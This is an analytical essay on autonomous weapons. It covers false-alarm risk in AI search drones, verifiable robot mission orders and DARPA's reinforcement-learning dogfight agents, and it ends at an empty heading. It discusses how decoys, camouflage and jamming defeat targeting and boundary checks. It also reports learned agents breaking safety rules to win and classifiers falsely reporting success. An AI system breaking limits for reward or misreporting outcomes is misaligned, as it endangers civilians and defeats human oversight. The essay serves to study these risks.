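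Ukraine's Hornet drone relies more on software. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes Nick Brown of the defence analysts Janes, who says Ukraine can launch hundreds towards "a rough target area" over 100 miles away. The AI, trained on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, then directs them onto military targets as they find them. Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost*, relying on Russian analysis of wreckage, reports that Hornets follow supply roads, lock on at about half a kilometre and strike at 200 kilometres an hour. The drone has a radio channel, so an operator may be able to intervene in some attacks, but would have only about nine seconds between lock-on and impact.

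The clearest case of harm involves a Russian Molniya drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays the New York Times' account. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that operators had directed the drone to the station and that its software then selected a target there. Its makers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a neighbouring building and did not reach one.

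The evidence that the drone was autonomous is fairly strong, although it comes mainly from Ukrainian investigators. Drones of this kind had no antennas for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone flying a pre-programmed route would not need them either. Stronger evidence comes from the unencrypted data on a recovered computer module, which included pictures of the terrain and code from which the investigators could read the categories of object that the drone would attack. The list of categories does not show which images the network will identify as a propane tank.

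None of these sources gives a false-alarm rate per civilian object, the number a planner would most want, and no such rate is public for Harpy, Brimstone, Bumblebee, Hornet or Molniya. A hit rate of 70–80 per cent on targets that pilots chose is no substitute, because it doesn't measure how often the software would pick a civilian lorry when searching on its own.

### Counting the vehicles in the box

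If a planner did have that rate, the risk would be simple to estimate. In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) multiplies η, the density of objects that could be mistaken for targets, by p, the chance that the recogniser falsely declares one of them a target. Over a searched area A, the expected number of false declarations is ηpA, and the chance of none is e^(−ηpA).

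In a hypothetical district, there are two non-target vehicles per square kilometre, and a recogniser wrongly identifies 1 per cent of them as targets.

| Search box | Non-target vehicles | Expected false declarations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 200 | 2 | 86% |
| 25 km² | 50 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 5 km² | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 km² | 2 | 0.02 | 2% |

The seeker would make two false declarations on average if it searched the whole of the largest box without attacking anything. A munition with one warhead can attack only once, so in that box it has an 86 per cent chance of hitting the wrong vehicle if no real target is there, and a lower chance if it may meet a real target first.

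The table also assumes that vehicles are scattered at random at a known density, that the drone passes each one once, and that every vehicle has the same 1 per cent chance of being falsely declared a target, independent of the others. A real planner would have to defend each of these assumptions. To establish the 1 per cent figure alone by the 3/n rule, testers would have to show the recogniser about 300 different non-target vehicles without a false alarm.

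The density of objects that could be mistaken for the target matters as much as the recogniser. Jacques notes that a munition looking for a Scud missile launcher in the desert will make far fewer false attacks than one looking for a command van near a motorway junction. Density is also why recognising targets from images instead of radar signals raises the expected number of false declarations so much. Suppose one civilian transmitter per 1,000 square kilometres resembles the radar that Harpy is hunting. Even if the receiver mistook every one for the target, a 100 square kilometre box would give only 0.1 expected false declarations, the same as the camera drone's 5 square kilometre box.

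### Whether a small box can make up for a mediocre classifier

Cutting the search box from 100 square kilometres to 5 reduces the expected number of false declarations twentyfold. A planner can redraw the box in seconds, while making a classifier twenty times more accurate could take years and might prove impossible. A small box is also easier to watch before launch, so the planner can count the vehicles in it instead of guessing their density. Anyone who has to use a mediocre classifier should start by shrinking the search box.

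It is difficult in practice, though, because targets move. A square box of 5 square kilometres has sides of about 2.2 kilometres, and a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour crosses it in just over two minutes. Unless somebody is watching the lorry at launch, it will probably have left the box by the time the munition arrives. Planners striking from over 100 miles away will therefore want bigger boxes.

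Civilian traffic also moves, so a drone that searches for longer meets more vehicles. Suppose the small box contains ten civilian vehicles at the start, and a fairly quiet road carries another 190 through it over the next hour, about three a minute. A drone that circles for the hour and sees them all meets 200 vehicles, as many as in the 100 square kilometre box, and its chance of a false declaration rises from 10 per cent to 86 per cent. If the planner allows three minutes of searching, the drone meets about twenty vehicles and the chance is about 18 per cent. The time window therefore matters as much as the area, and a small box searched for a long time may be no safer than a large one.

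The risk builds up over many flights, as with the patrol drone's sorties, so the ten per cent figure for one drone is almost irrelevant to a force that launches hundreds of Hornets. A hundred drones, each searching its own 5 square kilometre box, would produce ten expected false declarations, and the chance of none would be about one in 22,000. To keep the chance of any false declaration across the hundred flights below 10 per cent, the recogniser's error rate would have to be about one in 10,000 vehicles.

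One remedy is to require two drones to identify an object as a target before either attacks it. If their errors were independent, a 1 per cent error rate would fall to 0.01 per cent, but Jacques shows why they usually are not. In one example, the recogniser mistakes three kinds of non-target for targets 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time, an average of 10 per cent over the whole mix. A vehicle that one drone has misidentified is more likely to be of a confusing kind, so the chance that the next drone also misidentifies it is 14.5 per cent. Two drones running the same network and approaching from the same direction could make the same mistake far more often than that, much as two Patriot radars may both have reported a missile that was not there. Jacques suggests sending the drones in from different directions, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

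The Zaporizhzhia attack shows a different gap in the argument. The exposure formula counts only wrong objects, so it leaves out people near the right one and the 20 to 30 per cent of attacks that miss even with good terminal guidance and explode somewhere else. The operators had confined the drone's task to a single petrol station, about as small an area as a planner could draw, and the drone may have recognised its target correctly. But the order sent it to a place where civilians were likely to be, and it could not fly the last few metres reliably.

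### Choosing the confidence threshold

If the planner cannot make the search area any smaller, they can raise the confidence threshold, which reduces false attacks but misses more targets. Kish and colleagues calculated this trade-off for a munition searching for one target in an area with 25 lookalikes on average. The threshold that gave the best chance of striking the target, 53.5 per cent, also gave a 31.8 per cent chance of striking a lookalike. When they capped the chance of a false attack at 20 per cent, the chance of striking the target fell only to 48.3 per cent.

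The munition stays under the cap only if the planner's estimate of the density of lookalikes is right. If there are 50 lookalikes instead of 25, perhaps because a column of refugees has arrived, the drone would not flag the change, and the same formulas give a 35 per cent chance of a false attack at the same threshold.

Kish and colleagues also let the threshold vary during the flight. Without a cap, the best threshold loosened steadily until, near the end, the munition would attack anything it met. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. It makes sense if the only aim is to hit the target, because a munition about to self-destruct is otherwise wasted. A planner who cares about false attacks therefore has to impose a cap.

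Whoever chooses the threshold has to use data, which may not resemble the traffic in the box. Suppose a recogniser wrongly declares 0.5 per cent of cars and 10.5 per cent of civilian lorries to be military trucks. If cars make up 95 per cent of the test set and lorries the rest, the developers report an average error rate of 1 per cent. On a farm road at harvest time, where half the vehicles are lorries, the same network with the same threshold has an error rate of 5.5 per cent. With ten vehicles in the 5 square kilometre box, the chance of at least one false declaration rises from 10 per cent to 43 per cent.

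More data of the same kind would not necessarily fix this. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of war footage. That should help a network recognise Russian vehicles in mud, snow and smoke. To reduce false alarms, however, the footage would need to include many different civilian vehicles, and drones sent to look for an army may have filmed few. The Molniya software may have been trained on even less suitable data. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted by Rzeczpospolita, thinks its makers trained it in virtual reality.

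### Decoys and camouflage

An enemy who knows what the network recognises can add decoys that resemble it. If there are three decoy trucks in the 5 square kilometre box, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of fooling the recogniser, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent. A decoy in an empty field costs the attacker only a munition, but the enemy can also place one beside a farmhouse and draw the weapon there.

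Camouflage, by contrast, makes real targets score lower. At first this harms only the attacker, whose drones self-destruct without finding anything. It endangers civilians when the planner responds by lowering the threshold. On the performance curve in Kish and colleagues' examples, a sensor set to recognise half of real targets also declares about 1 per cent of lookalikes to be targets. If it is set to recognise 90 per cent of real targets, that rate rises to about 8 per cent. In the small box, this raises the chance of a false declaration from 10 per cent to 56 per cent. Camouflage would make the actual trade-off worse than the one on the curve.

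According to The Decoder, the networks in Ukraine are also meant to recognise decoys and camouflage that fool human eyes. They may well do so in many cases, since a camera can pick up cues that a tired pilot misses. But no measured success rate is public, and each side can keep changing its decoys after the other has trained its network.

### When the box is in the wrong place

Even the box, which is meant to be the reliable part of the order, depends on the drone's estimate of its own position. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert warns that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. Suppose jamming blocks satellite navigation and the drone's position estimate drifts by 1 per cent of the distance flown, or 2 kilometres. If the drift runs parallel to one side of a square 5 square kilometre box, about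 nine-tenths of the ground the drone searches lies outside the box. With a square 100 square kilometre box, one-fifth does. In both cases the software's boundary check passes, because it uses the same wrong position.

Small boxes do the most to limit false declarations, but navigation errors also make them less effective more easily than large ones. A planner who knows the maximum error can shrink the box to allow for it. If the error could reach 500 metres, the drone must stay that far inside every edge, which leaves 81 square kilometres of the 100-square-kilometre box but only about 1.5 of the 5-square-kilometre one. The order can also require the drone to abort when its estimated error grows too large, though under heavy jamming that might end most flights before they reached the target.

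Developers have responded to jamming by building drones that navigate with cameras. The Russian V2U drone compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports Ukrainian intelligence's assessment that this is meant to reduce the drone's dependence on satellite navigation. The approach is sensible, but it means that keeping the drone inside its search area also depends on recognition. If snow or shelling has changed the ground since the photographs were taken, the drone may mistake its location and search the wrong village.

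A self-destruct timer limits how far a drone can travel, and it keeps working under jamming. A drone that flies at no more than 200 kilometres an hour and self-destructs after 48 minutes cannot get more than 160 kilometres from its launch point in still air, wherever its software calculates it to be. However, the area within that distance is about 80,000 square kilometres.

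## Mission orders written so that machines can check them

A search munition can work from a short order because it flies out, looks for one kind of target and destroys either the target or itself. A robot that spends hours at sea needs a longer order, with several tasks, different limits on each, and instructions for what to do when a task fails. A longer order gives the planner more chances to make mistakes, such as forgetting to say what the robot should do if it cannot find the ship it has to protect, or setting a limit that none of its sensors can check.

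Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Robert McGhee and Duane Davis of the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, have spent decades on a way of writing orders that lets a computer find such mistakes before launch. According to their project page, *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, checking the orders can give commanders confidence that distant robots "will not do what they are forbidden to do". Whether checking can do this depends on which part of the robot might go wrong.

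### Three layers, modelled on a submarine's crew

The group's software design, the Rational Behavior Model, dates from 1993 and divides the work roughly as a submarine's crew does. The Execution Level, like the junior crew, moves the rudder and diving planes and sets the engine speed. The Tactical Level, like the officers on watch, combines these actions into tasks such as following waypoints or searching an area. It also maintains the robot's model of its surroundings. The Strategic Level, like the captain, selects the next task.

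*Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles* (Brutzman, Davis and colleagues, 2013) explains that the Strategic Level does no calculations about time or space. It holds no position or sonar data. It starts a task, waits for the Tactical Level to report how the task ended, and looks up what comes next. An approaching breach of a limit therefore shows up first at the Tactical Level, and the Strategic Level can respond only if the Tactical Level reports it.

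In Phoenix, a robot submarine that the school tested at sea in the mid-1990s, the captain's layer chose tasks by logical inference from a set of rules and facts. This worked, but nobody could prove in general that a given set of rules would produce the intended mission. For Phoenix's successor, Aries, the group switched to a fixed table of tasks. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a report funded by the defence company Raytheon, says that this let researchers prove Aries's missions correct by going through every possible outcome.

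### Why someone can rehearse every version of a mission

The table is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each current state and input. Here the states are tasks and the inputs are reports of how a task ended, so the rule is next task = δ(current task, outcome).

*Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme in which a task can succeed, fail, or end in a "constraint", which means that carrying on would break a limit. An earlier position paper, *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), also uses the constraint outcome when a task runs out of time or when the robot cannot tell whether the task succeeded.

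The group's standard example sends a robot submarine to search two areas, take a sample and meet another vehicle. With only success and failure, the order looks like this:

| Task | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| 2. Take a sample from area A | Task 3 | Task 5 |
| 3. Search area B | Task 4 | Task 4 |
| 4. Meet the other vehicle in area C | Task 5 | Task 5 |
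| 5. Return to the recovery point | Mission complete | Abort |

The possible missions are easiest to count from the end. Tasks 3, 4 and 5 can each end in two ways, and tasks 3 and 4 always lead to the next task, so there are two possible runs from task 5, four from task 4 and eight from task 3. Task 2 leads to either task 3 or task 5, which gives 8 + 2 = 10 runs. Task 1 leads to either task 2 or task 3, which gives 10 + 8 = 18 possible missions. Adding the constraint outcome raises the number, but five tasks with at most three outcomes each and no loops can never produce more than 3 to the power 5, or 243.

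In the group's simulator, the program announces a task, a person types how it ended, and the program announces the next one. An officer could work through all 18 missions in an afternoon and approve the order knowing every sequence of tasks it allows. Nobody could test the patrol drone's network this way. The mission table can be tested because it receives one of three words instead of an image, after a component below it has turned the image into that word.

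At first the group banned loops, so that every mission had to end. But a drone guarding a ship may have to repeat the same tasks for hours, so later versions allow loops with time-outs. The number of possible missions then grows very quickly. If each pass through a loop can follow either of two paths, 20 passes allow about a million different sequences.

A computer can still check such an order because it does not have to list the sequences. To check whether a drone could ever attack without approval, the computer deletes the arrow that leads onward from "approved" and looks for a remaining chain of arrows from launch to attack. If there is none, no series of outcomes can lead to an unapproved attack, however long the mission lasts. "No attack task before the approval task succeeds" is then a hard limit, provided the software follows the table.

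### How limits get into the order

Planners write these missions in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured text format that people can read and programs can translate into a particular robot's commands. One search task for Aries specifies a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres and a required detection probability of 0.8. The order leaves the route to the Tactical Level.

The planner then attaches limits to the whole mission or to particular tasks. In the standard example, the submarine must keep its navigation error within set bounds throughout. During the first four tasks it must also stay either 1,000 metres from shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep. A no-go zone works the same way. In the 2013 paper, Brutzman and colleagues imagine a robot following an enemy submarine that enters a protected marine reserve. The robot must either abandon the mission and go home or ask its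 commander to decide.

Time limits end a task after a preset period, even if the software running it gets stuck. Permissions are usually separate tasks in which the robot sends a request, and the next step depends on the answer.

The Mission Execution Ontology is a formal list of the kinds of thing a mission can contain and how they may relate to one another. Under its rules, a mission must have exactly one first task, a task may not come after itself, and each outcome may lead to at most one next task. A program called a reasoner checks a mission order against these rules and can find, for example, a task that no route reaches.

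*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes two relations for comparing an order with the robot, "canExecute" for tasks and "canIdentify" for limits. If an order forbids firing at ships with red cross markings, and nobody has listed a component of the drone that can detect such markings, the drone does not qualify for the mission. This check is useful because it catches orders that sound humane but that the machine has no means of obeying.

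The checks miss some errors, though. If a planner means to set a maximum depth of 50 metres but types 75, the order is still valid. The ontology's language, OWL, comes from the web, where missing facts are normal, so if an order names no first task, the reasoner may infer that one exists but is unstated. If an order names two first tasks, the reasoner may conclude that they are the same task under different names. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge both behaviours and in 2022 were exploring a different standard for the checks.

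### Defending a merchant ship from pirates

In the group's most complete example involving lethal force, an armed drone must protect a merchant ship from pirates in small boats. Brutzman and McGhee (2019) diagram this mission task by task in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*.

The drone launches on human orders, flies to the ship's estimated position, finds the ship and follows it from beyond the range of small arms. It reports at intervals and checks whether its orders have changed. If the commander decides to escalate, the drone first confirms its authority for the mission. It then passes close enough to photograph every nearby boat. It classifies each boat as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, using the boat's behaviour or by matching signals and images. A person must confirm those classifications before anyone can authorise lethal force.

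If the confirmation does not come, the drone goes back to following the merchant ship. It may still be useful there for reporting what is happening, but waiting does not bring it closer to an attack.

Once the classifications are confirmed and the decision is made to proceed, the drone warns the pirates by loudspeaker, lights, siren, smoke and radio, and watches how they respond. The commander may order further warnings, including a warning shot. The drone attacks only when lethal force is authorised, starting with the boats that most threaten the ship, and may continue only while the authorisation stands. Separate branches deal with low fuel, low ammunition, time-outs and a lost radio link. If the link is lost, the drone goes to its recovery point.

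One of the drawing rules could undo much of this, because a drone whose task fails follows the success branch if the planner gave that task no failure branch. That is reasonable for a search, where the drone can move on whether or not it found anything. On the confirmation task, however, a failed request for confirmation would lead to the same next step as a successful one. The ontology allows at most one next task per outcome but doesn't require one, so a forgotten branch may not count as an error. Permission tasks need a stricter rule, under which anything other than an explicit yes leads away from the attack.

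The piracy mission exists as diagrams and simulations. Phoenix and Aries went to sea, but neither carried ethical limits in its mission software. By 2020 the group had also simulated a man-overboard rescue with all three outcomes, in which a person typed in each task's result. This tests the mission order well but provides no evidence about whether a drone can tell a pirate boat from a fishing boat.

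### Supervision without constant contact

In the 2017 position paper, Brutzman and colleagues claim that people can ethically supervise autonomous systems "without constant communications". This is convincing for limits on place and time. A drone can stay out of a zone or stop at noon without a radio link, as long as it has the correct position and time.

Requiring the drone to ask a person for permission during the mission is harder, because the drone then needs a working link at that moment, though not for most of the flight. A well-written order forbids the attack if the link fails. That protects the fishermen nearby but may also let the pirates board the merchant ship, which gives the pirates a strong reason to jam the link. Commanders who expect jamming will want a way around this.

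In their 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues allow people to give authorisation and confirmation either in real time or in advance, with the answer stored on the drone. Advance approval removes the need for a communications link, but the person giving it has not seen the boat that will be attacked. They approve only a description, such as "small boats attacking the ship", and the drone's software decides which boats fit it. The drone then works much like a search munition, though it follows a more careful sequence of steps before it fires.

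A live confirmation is only as reliable as the information available to the person giving it. In another of the group's scenarios, an enemy hides transmitters on a hospital ship so that it emits an attacker's signals. A drone swarm that reacts to signal strength alone attacks the ship. With an identification step and a human checkpoint added, the person refuses to approve the attack, and the swarm searches for the intruders instead. The person decides correctly because the scenario was written to give them the information they needed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was also a human checkpoint, but it lacked that kind of information.

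### When the robot reports the wrong outcome

Suppose the piracy drone uses a neural network to classify boats, and the network labels a fishing boat a pirate boat. The classification task still counts as successful, so every check on the order passes and the mission continues as the officer rehearsed it.

The group opposes using AI to choose the sequence of tasks, because nobody could then test the sequence in full. It is more willing to accept AI within a single task at the Tactical Level, reasoning that the mission table already lists a response to every outcome. If a learned search routine gets lost, the task fails and the mission moves on, and a time-out stops any routine that doesn't finish.

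This is a good way to contain a learned component that fails visibly. It is much less effective when the component wrongly reports success or does not recognise that the robot is about to break a limit. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach. They also leave the exact conditions for success, failure and breach outside the model, for developers to describe separately. The "canIdentify" relation has no error rate, so a camera that recognises 98 per cent of hospital ships and one that recognises 60 per cent can both be recorded as able to identify them.

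The chance that a false label survives depends heavily on the person who confirms the classifications, but the order is equally valid however many errors that person catches. In an invented example, the network mislabels one fishing boat in 50 as a pirate, and the drone photographs 20 fishing boats. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. If the person catches nine errors in ten, the chance that a false label survives falls to about 4 per cent. If the person catches only half, because the photographs are poor or the network is usually right, it is about 18 per cent.

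Working underwater helps somewhat. According to the 2013 paper, few civilians are there, charts show most seabed structures, and trawlers are easy to locate. A robot submarine can therefore rely more on measured positions and less on recognition. The argument is much weaker on the surface, where a pirate's skiff may be identical to a fisherman's.

The 2020 report also recommends that navies qualify robots for particular missions, much as they qualify sailors. It proposes four levels, from rescuing someone close to the ship to using lethal force against an enemy who practises deception. Qualification is the right place to test the learned parts, but the process was still a recommendation. Its results would be statistical, so the 3/n rule would apply.

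Brutzman and colleagues criticise reinforcement learning because a policy trained on rewards may break an ethical limit to complete the mission, and because its behaviour is hard to prove correct. Both criticisms are fair, but the guarantee the paper offers instead covers the sequence of tasks, while a learned policy usually does the sensing and steering within a task. A designer could use both, with the mission table setting out when a learned policy may run and what must happen first.

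### A mission plan as a legal instrument

An order can pass every check and still leave doubt about who approved it or whether the robot is running the approved version. The 2020 report suggests digital signatures and encryption for mission orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) goes further and proposes turning the approved plan into a registered legal instrument. The proposed scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, mainly concerns AI agents in business and government, but the paper includes a section on defence.

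A military planner would write the plan in the usual format and attach a fixed rule to each relevant paragraph. Each rule would state a condition, the action it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must give. When an officer approves the plan, a cryptographic record would tie the approval to that officer and that version of the plan. A separate chip on the vehicle would check each manoeuvre against the rules and block any that fall outside them, even without a radio link.

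Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional exercise, Operation ACME VIGIL, in which a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains that block its signal. Four rules run on the drone and two more on a remote system, which checks the drone's records once contact returns. A version of the wider architecture is running in simulation on a supercomputer to compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without it. The results, the formal specification and the analysis of possible attacks are still to come, and the group has left lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

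After losing contact, the drone is still authorised to work until it reaches a limit in the plan, such as the edge of the area or the end of the permitted period. Suppose the plan runs for 60 minutes, the link drops after five, and the commander cancels the mission after ten. The cancellation cannot reach the drone, which may carry on for another 50 minutes. This hardly matters for a rescue drone, but a ceasefire could begin while an armed drone is still operating. The expiry time therefore sets the longest delay before a recall takes effect, and a planner who expects to lose contact should choose it accordingly.

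The plan must also specify what the drone does when its authority ends, since an aircraft over a mountain cannot simply stop. The drone needs a backup manoeuvre, such as flying home along a fixed route, that remains permitted after all other permissions have lapsed.

For defence missions, the plan would limit the area, period and target classes, though the limits on target classes would still depend on the system recognising targets correctly. Blycha and colleagues leave the commander and the legal officer to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also propose that some kinds of attack require separate approval from each of several designated officers. If those approvals have to arrive by radio, a drone that has lost contact cannot carry out such an attack.

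## A reinforcement-learning agent that flew a fighter in mock combat

Brutzman and colleagues distrust reinforcement learning because a policy trained on rewards may break a limit to complete its mission, or break one that nobody put into the rewards. Both problems came up in Air Combat Evolution, a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began in 2019 to have software fly dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft within sight of each other). By September 2023 learned policies were flying a real jet against a human pilot, and officials reported no violations of the training rules. Engineers had by then written more of the rules into training, but they had also put the software in an aircraft that could take control away from it, so it is hard to say how much the training contributed to that result.

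### How an agent learns to dogfight

The programme started in simulation. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), eight teams spent less than a year developing agents, programs that each flew a simulated F-16 fighter. The agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other teams' agents and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. Lockheed Martin's agent came second and also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course. Its developers, Pope, Ide and colleagues, explain how they built it in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021).

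A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly receives the state of the world, returns an action and gets a numerical reward. Over many simulated fights, training adjusts the agent's network to favour actions that led to a higher total reward. For Lockheed's agent, the state included its own position, speed, attitude and fuel, and the opponent's position, speed and attitude, all without sensor error. Each action set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle, and the agent chose a new one 50 times a second.

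In the contest itself, an agent was rewarded only for damaging its opponent, which it did by pointing its aircraft's nose almost exactly at the opponent from between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Damage per second at a distance of d feet was (3,000 − d)/2,500, which is 1 at 500 feet and 0.4 at 2,000 feet. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet. If neither had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

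An untrained agent hardly ever points its nose at the opponent, so it would have had almost no rewards to learn from. Lockheed's engineers therefore added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent. They trained three networks with different rewards, one to manoeuvre for position and two to concentrate on shooting. A fourth network, the selector, chose among them ten times a second. The agents practised against 30 opponents as well as against themselves, and the three lower networks took up to a month to train.

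Pope and colleagues also found that the same network, given the same inputs, returned outputs that differed by about a millionth on different graphics processors. At 50 decisions a second, these differences compounded until some wins became losses. The engineers fixed this by truncating the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two. Without such a fix, an investigator who wants to replay a learned policy's decisions after an accident needs the same type of graphics processor as well as the recorded inputs.

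### A rule nobody had put in the simulator

Heron's agent won with a tactic that human pilots would not use. The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, reported that the agent turned straight at its opponent, fired as they closed, and swerved away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. During training, human pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. Keeping that distance prevents accidents and also makes sense in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

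The agent clearly broke the 500-foot rule. It is less clear whether it broke the ban on facing off, because the real flights of 2023 included head-on engagements, but officials reported no violations. The rules probably forbid firing the gun head-on but allow some other head-on approaches.

Lockheed's rewards show how such a tactic can develop without anyone intending it. The two shooting networks lost points whenever the aircraft's nose pointed away from the opponent, but their score didn't depend on the direction of attack. They learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The positioning network was penalised for getting too close, but only behind the opponent, to stop the agent overshooting. In a head-on pass the penalty was practically zero. Pope and colleagues also don't list a collision among the ways a fight could end.

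The agents had not been trained to follow combat training rules at that stage, according to Warrior Maven, a defence news site. They also had no rule against overloading the airframe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that engineers added one before the live flights. Human pilots follow such rules in a simulator without being told, so developers can easily leave them out when training an agent.

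### Penalties that winning can outweigh

Once engineers have noticed a missing rule, the easiest way to add it is to subtract points for breaking it. The agent then maximises

E[Σ γ^t (r_t − λc_t)]

where E is the average over fights, r_t is the reward at step t, c_t measures how badly the agent breaks the rule at that step, and λ is the price of a breach. The discount γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less.

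Lockheed's agent had a penalty of this kind for flying near the 1,000-foot floor. It began at about 1,400 feet and reached nearly its full value of 4 points per step by 1,200 feet. But the selector earned up to 5 points per step for holding the opponent in its sights. At 1,150 feet, with a good shot, it therefore scored about 5 − 4 = 1 point per step, while climbing away and losing the shot scored zero or slightly less. Going through the floor would still lose the fight, but the penalty alone was too small to make climbing away from a good shot the higher-scoring choice.

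Discounting further reduces the weight given to distant consequences. The selector's discount factor was 0.99 per decision, so at ten decisions a second, a loss 30 seconds later carried about a twentieth of its full weight.

In tests, the version Lockheed entered in the final did not hit the floor in 300 fights. A version with one day less training hit it three times in 300, as did a version whose selector had no altitude penalty, although its lower networks had kept theirs. With only 300 fights each, the difference between none and three could easily be luck. One early version, which did have the penalty, hit the floor five times in 100 fights against a single opponent. Lockheed chose its finalist by win-loss record.

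Engineers can raise λ, but a penalty also has less effect when a breach is uncertain. If a manoeuvre gains 5 points and carries a 1 per cent chance of a breach, the penalty must exceed 500 points to deter the agent. With a penalty that large, the agent may learn to stay out of the fight.

### Limits that hold on average

Constrained training spares engineers from having to guess the price. They set a limit d on the total cost, and the training method looks for the policy π that earns the most within it:

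maximise E[Σ r_t], subject to E[Σ c_t] ≤ d

Suppose the cost of a fight is the number of feet by which the agent comes inside the 500-foot separation rule at its closest point, and engineers set d at 2 feet. Two invented policies both meet the limit:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Fights that break the rule | 100 in 1,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
| Closest distance in those fights | 480 feet | 100 feet |
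| Cost of each of those fights | 20 feet | 400 feet |
| Average cost over all fights | 2 feet | 2 feet |

Policy A often breaks the rule by a small margin but would probably never cause an accident. Policy B flies well in 995 of 1,000 fights and very dangerously in the other five. If B wins more often, the training method will select it over A.

Limiting the average cost to 2 feet means that a collision, which has a cost of 500 feet, can happen in at most 2/500 of fights, or one in 250. This follows from Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity that is never negative. But no air force would accept one collision in 250 practice fights.

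Engineers could instead score each fight 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is then the probability of a breach, which is what a planner wants to limit. With the limit d at 0.5 per cent, however, policy B passes and the much less dangerous policy A fails. A better specification would use two limits, a loose one for any breach and a far stricter one for passes closer than, say, 200 feet.

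Whichever cost they choose, the average covers only simulated fights. Suppose policy B makes its 100-foot passes only against opponents who turn sharply towards it, and one simulated opponent in 200 does this. If one real opponent in ten does so, the same policy's average cost rises to 40 feet, twenty times the limit.

### Into a real aircraft

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force Test Pilot School operates it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In December 2022, four developers flew their agents on it against simulated opponents. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

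The campaign had included 21 test flights by September 2023. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during it. That September, the X-62A flew mock combat against a manned F-16. The agents flew defensively at first, then offensively, then nose-to-nose, and the two jets came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. If 1,200 miles an hour was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in just over a second, leaving a human very little time to take over.

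Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disconnect the agent. According to Kohler, they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. The aircraft also has "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s and, according to the aviation news service The Air Current, monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said that every flight was rated "low risk", no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. He called the agents "completely unproven robots", so the rating was based on the aircraft.

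Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, set further limits for its own agents. In Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an engineer on the project says that a fight had to stop if, among other criteria, an aircraft went below 10,000 feet or the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other. These margins were wide compared with the 1,000-foot floor in the simulated contest and the 500-foot separation rule for human training. A separation of 2,000 feet was twice the distance at which the crew would have had to stop.

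The flights also revealed a missing rule. Pilots told Shield AI that its agent closed too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, and suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance. The engineers added it to training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. It calls the rule a constraint but does not specify whether training penalised fast closure or limited its average. The agent had already flown millions of simulated fights a day, but nobody noticed the problem until a pilot sitting in the jet complained.

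### What the clean record is worth

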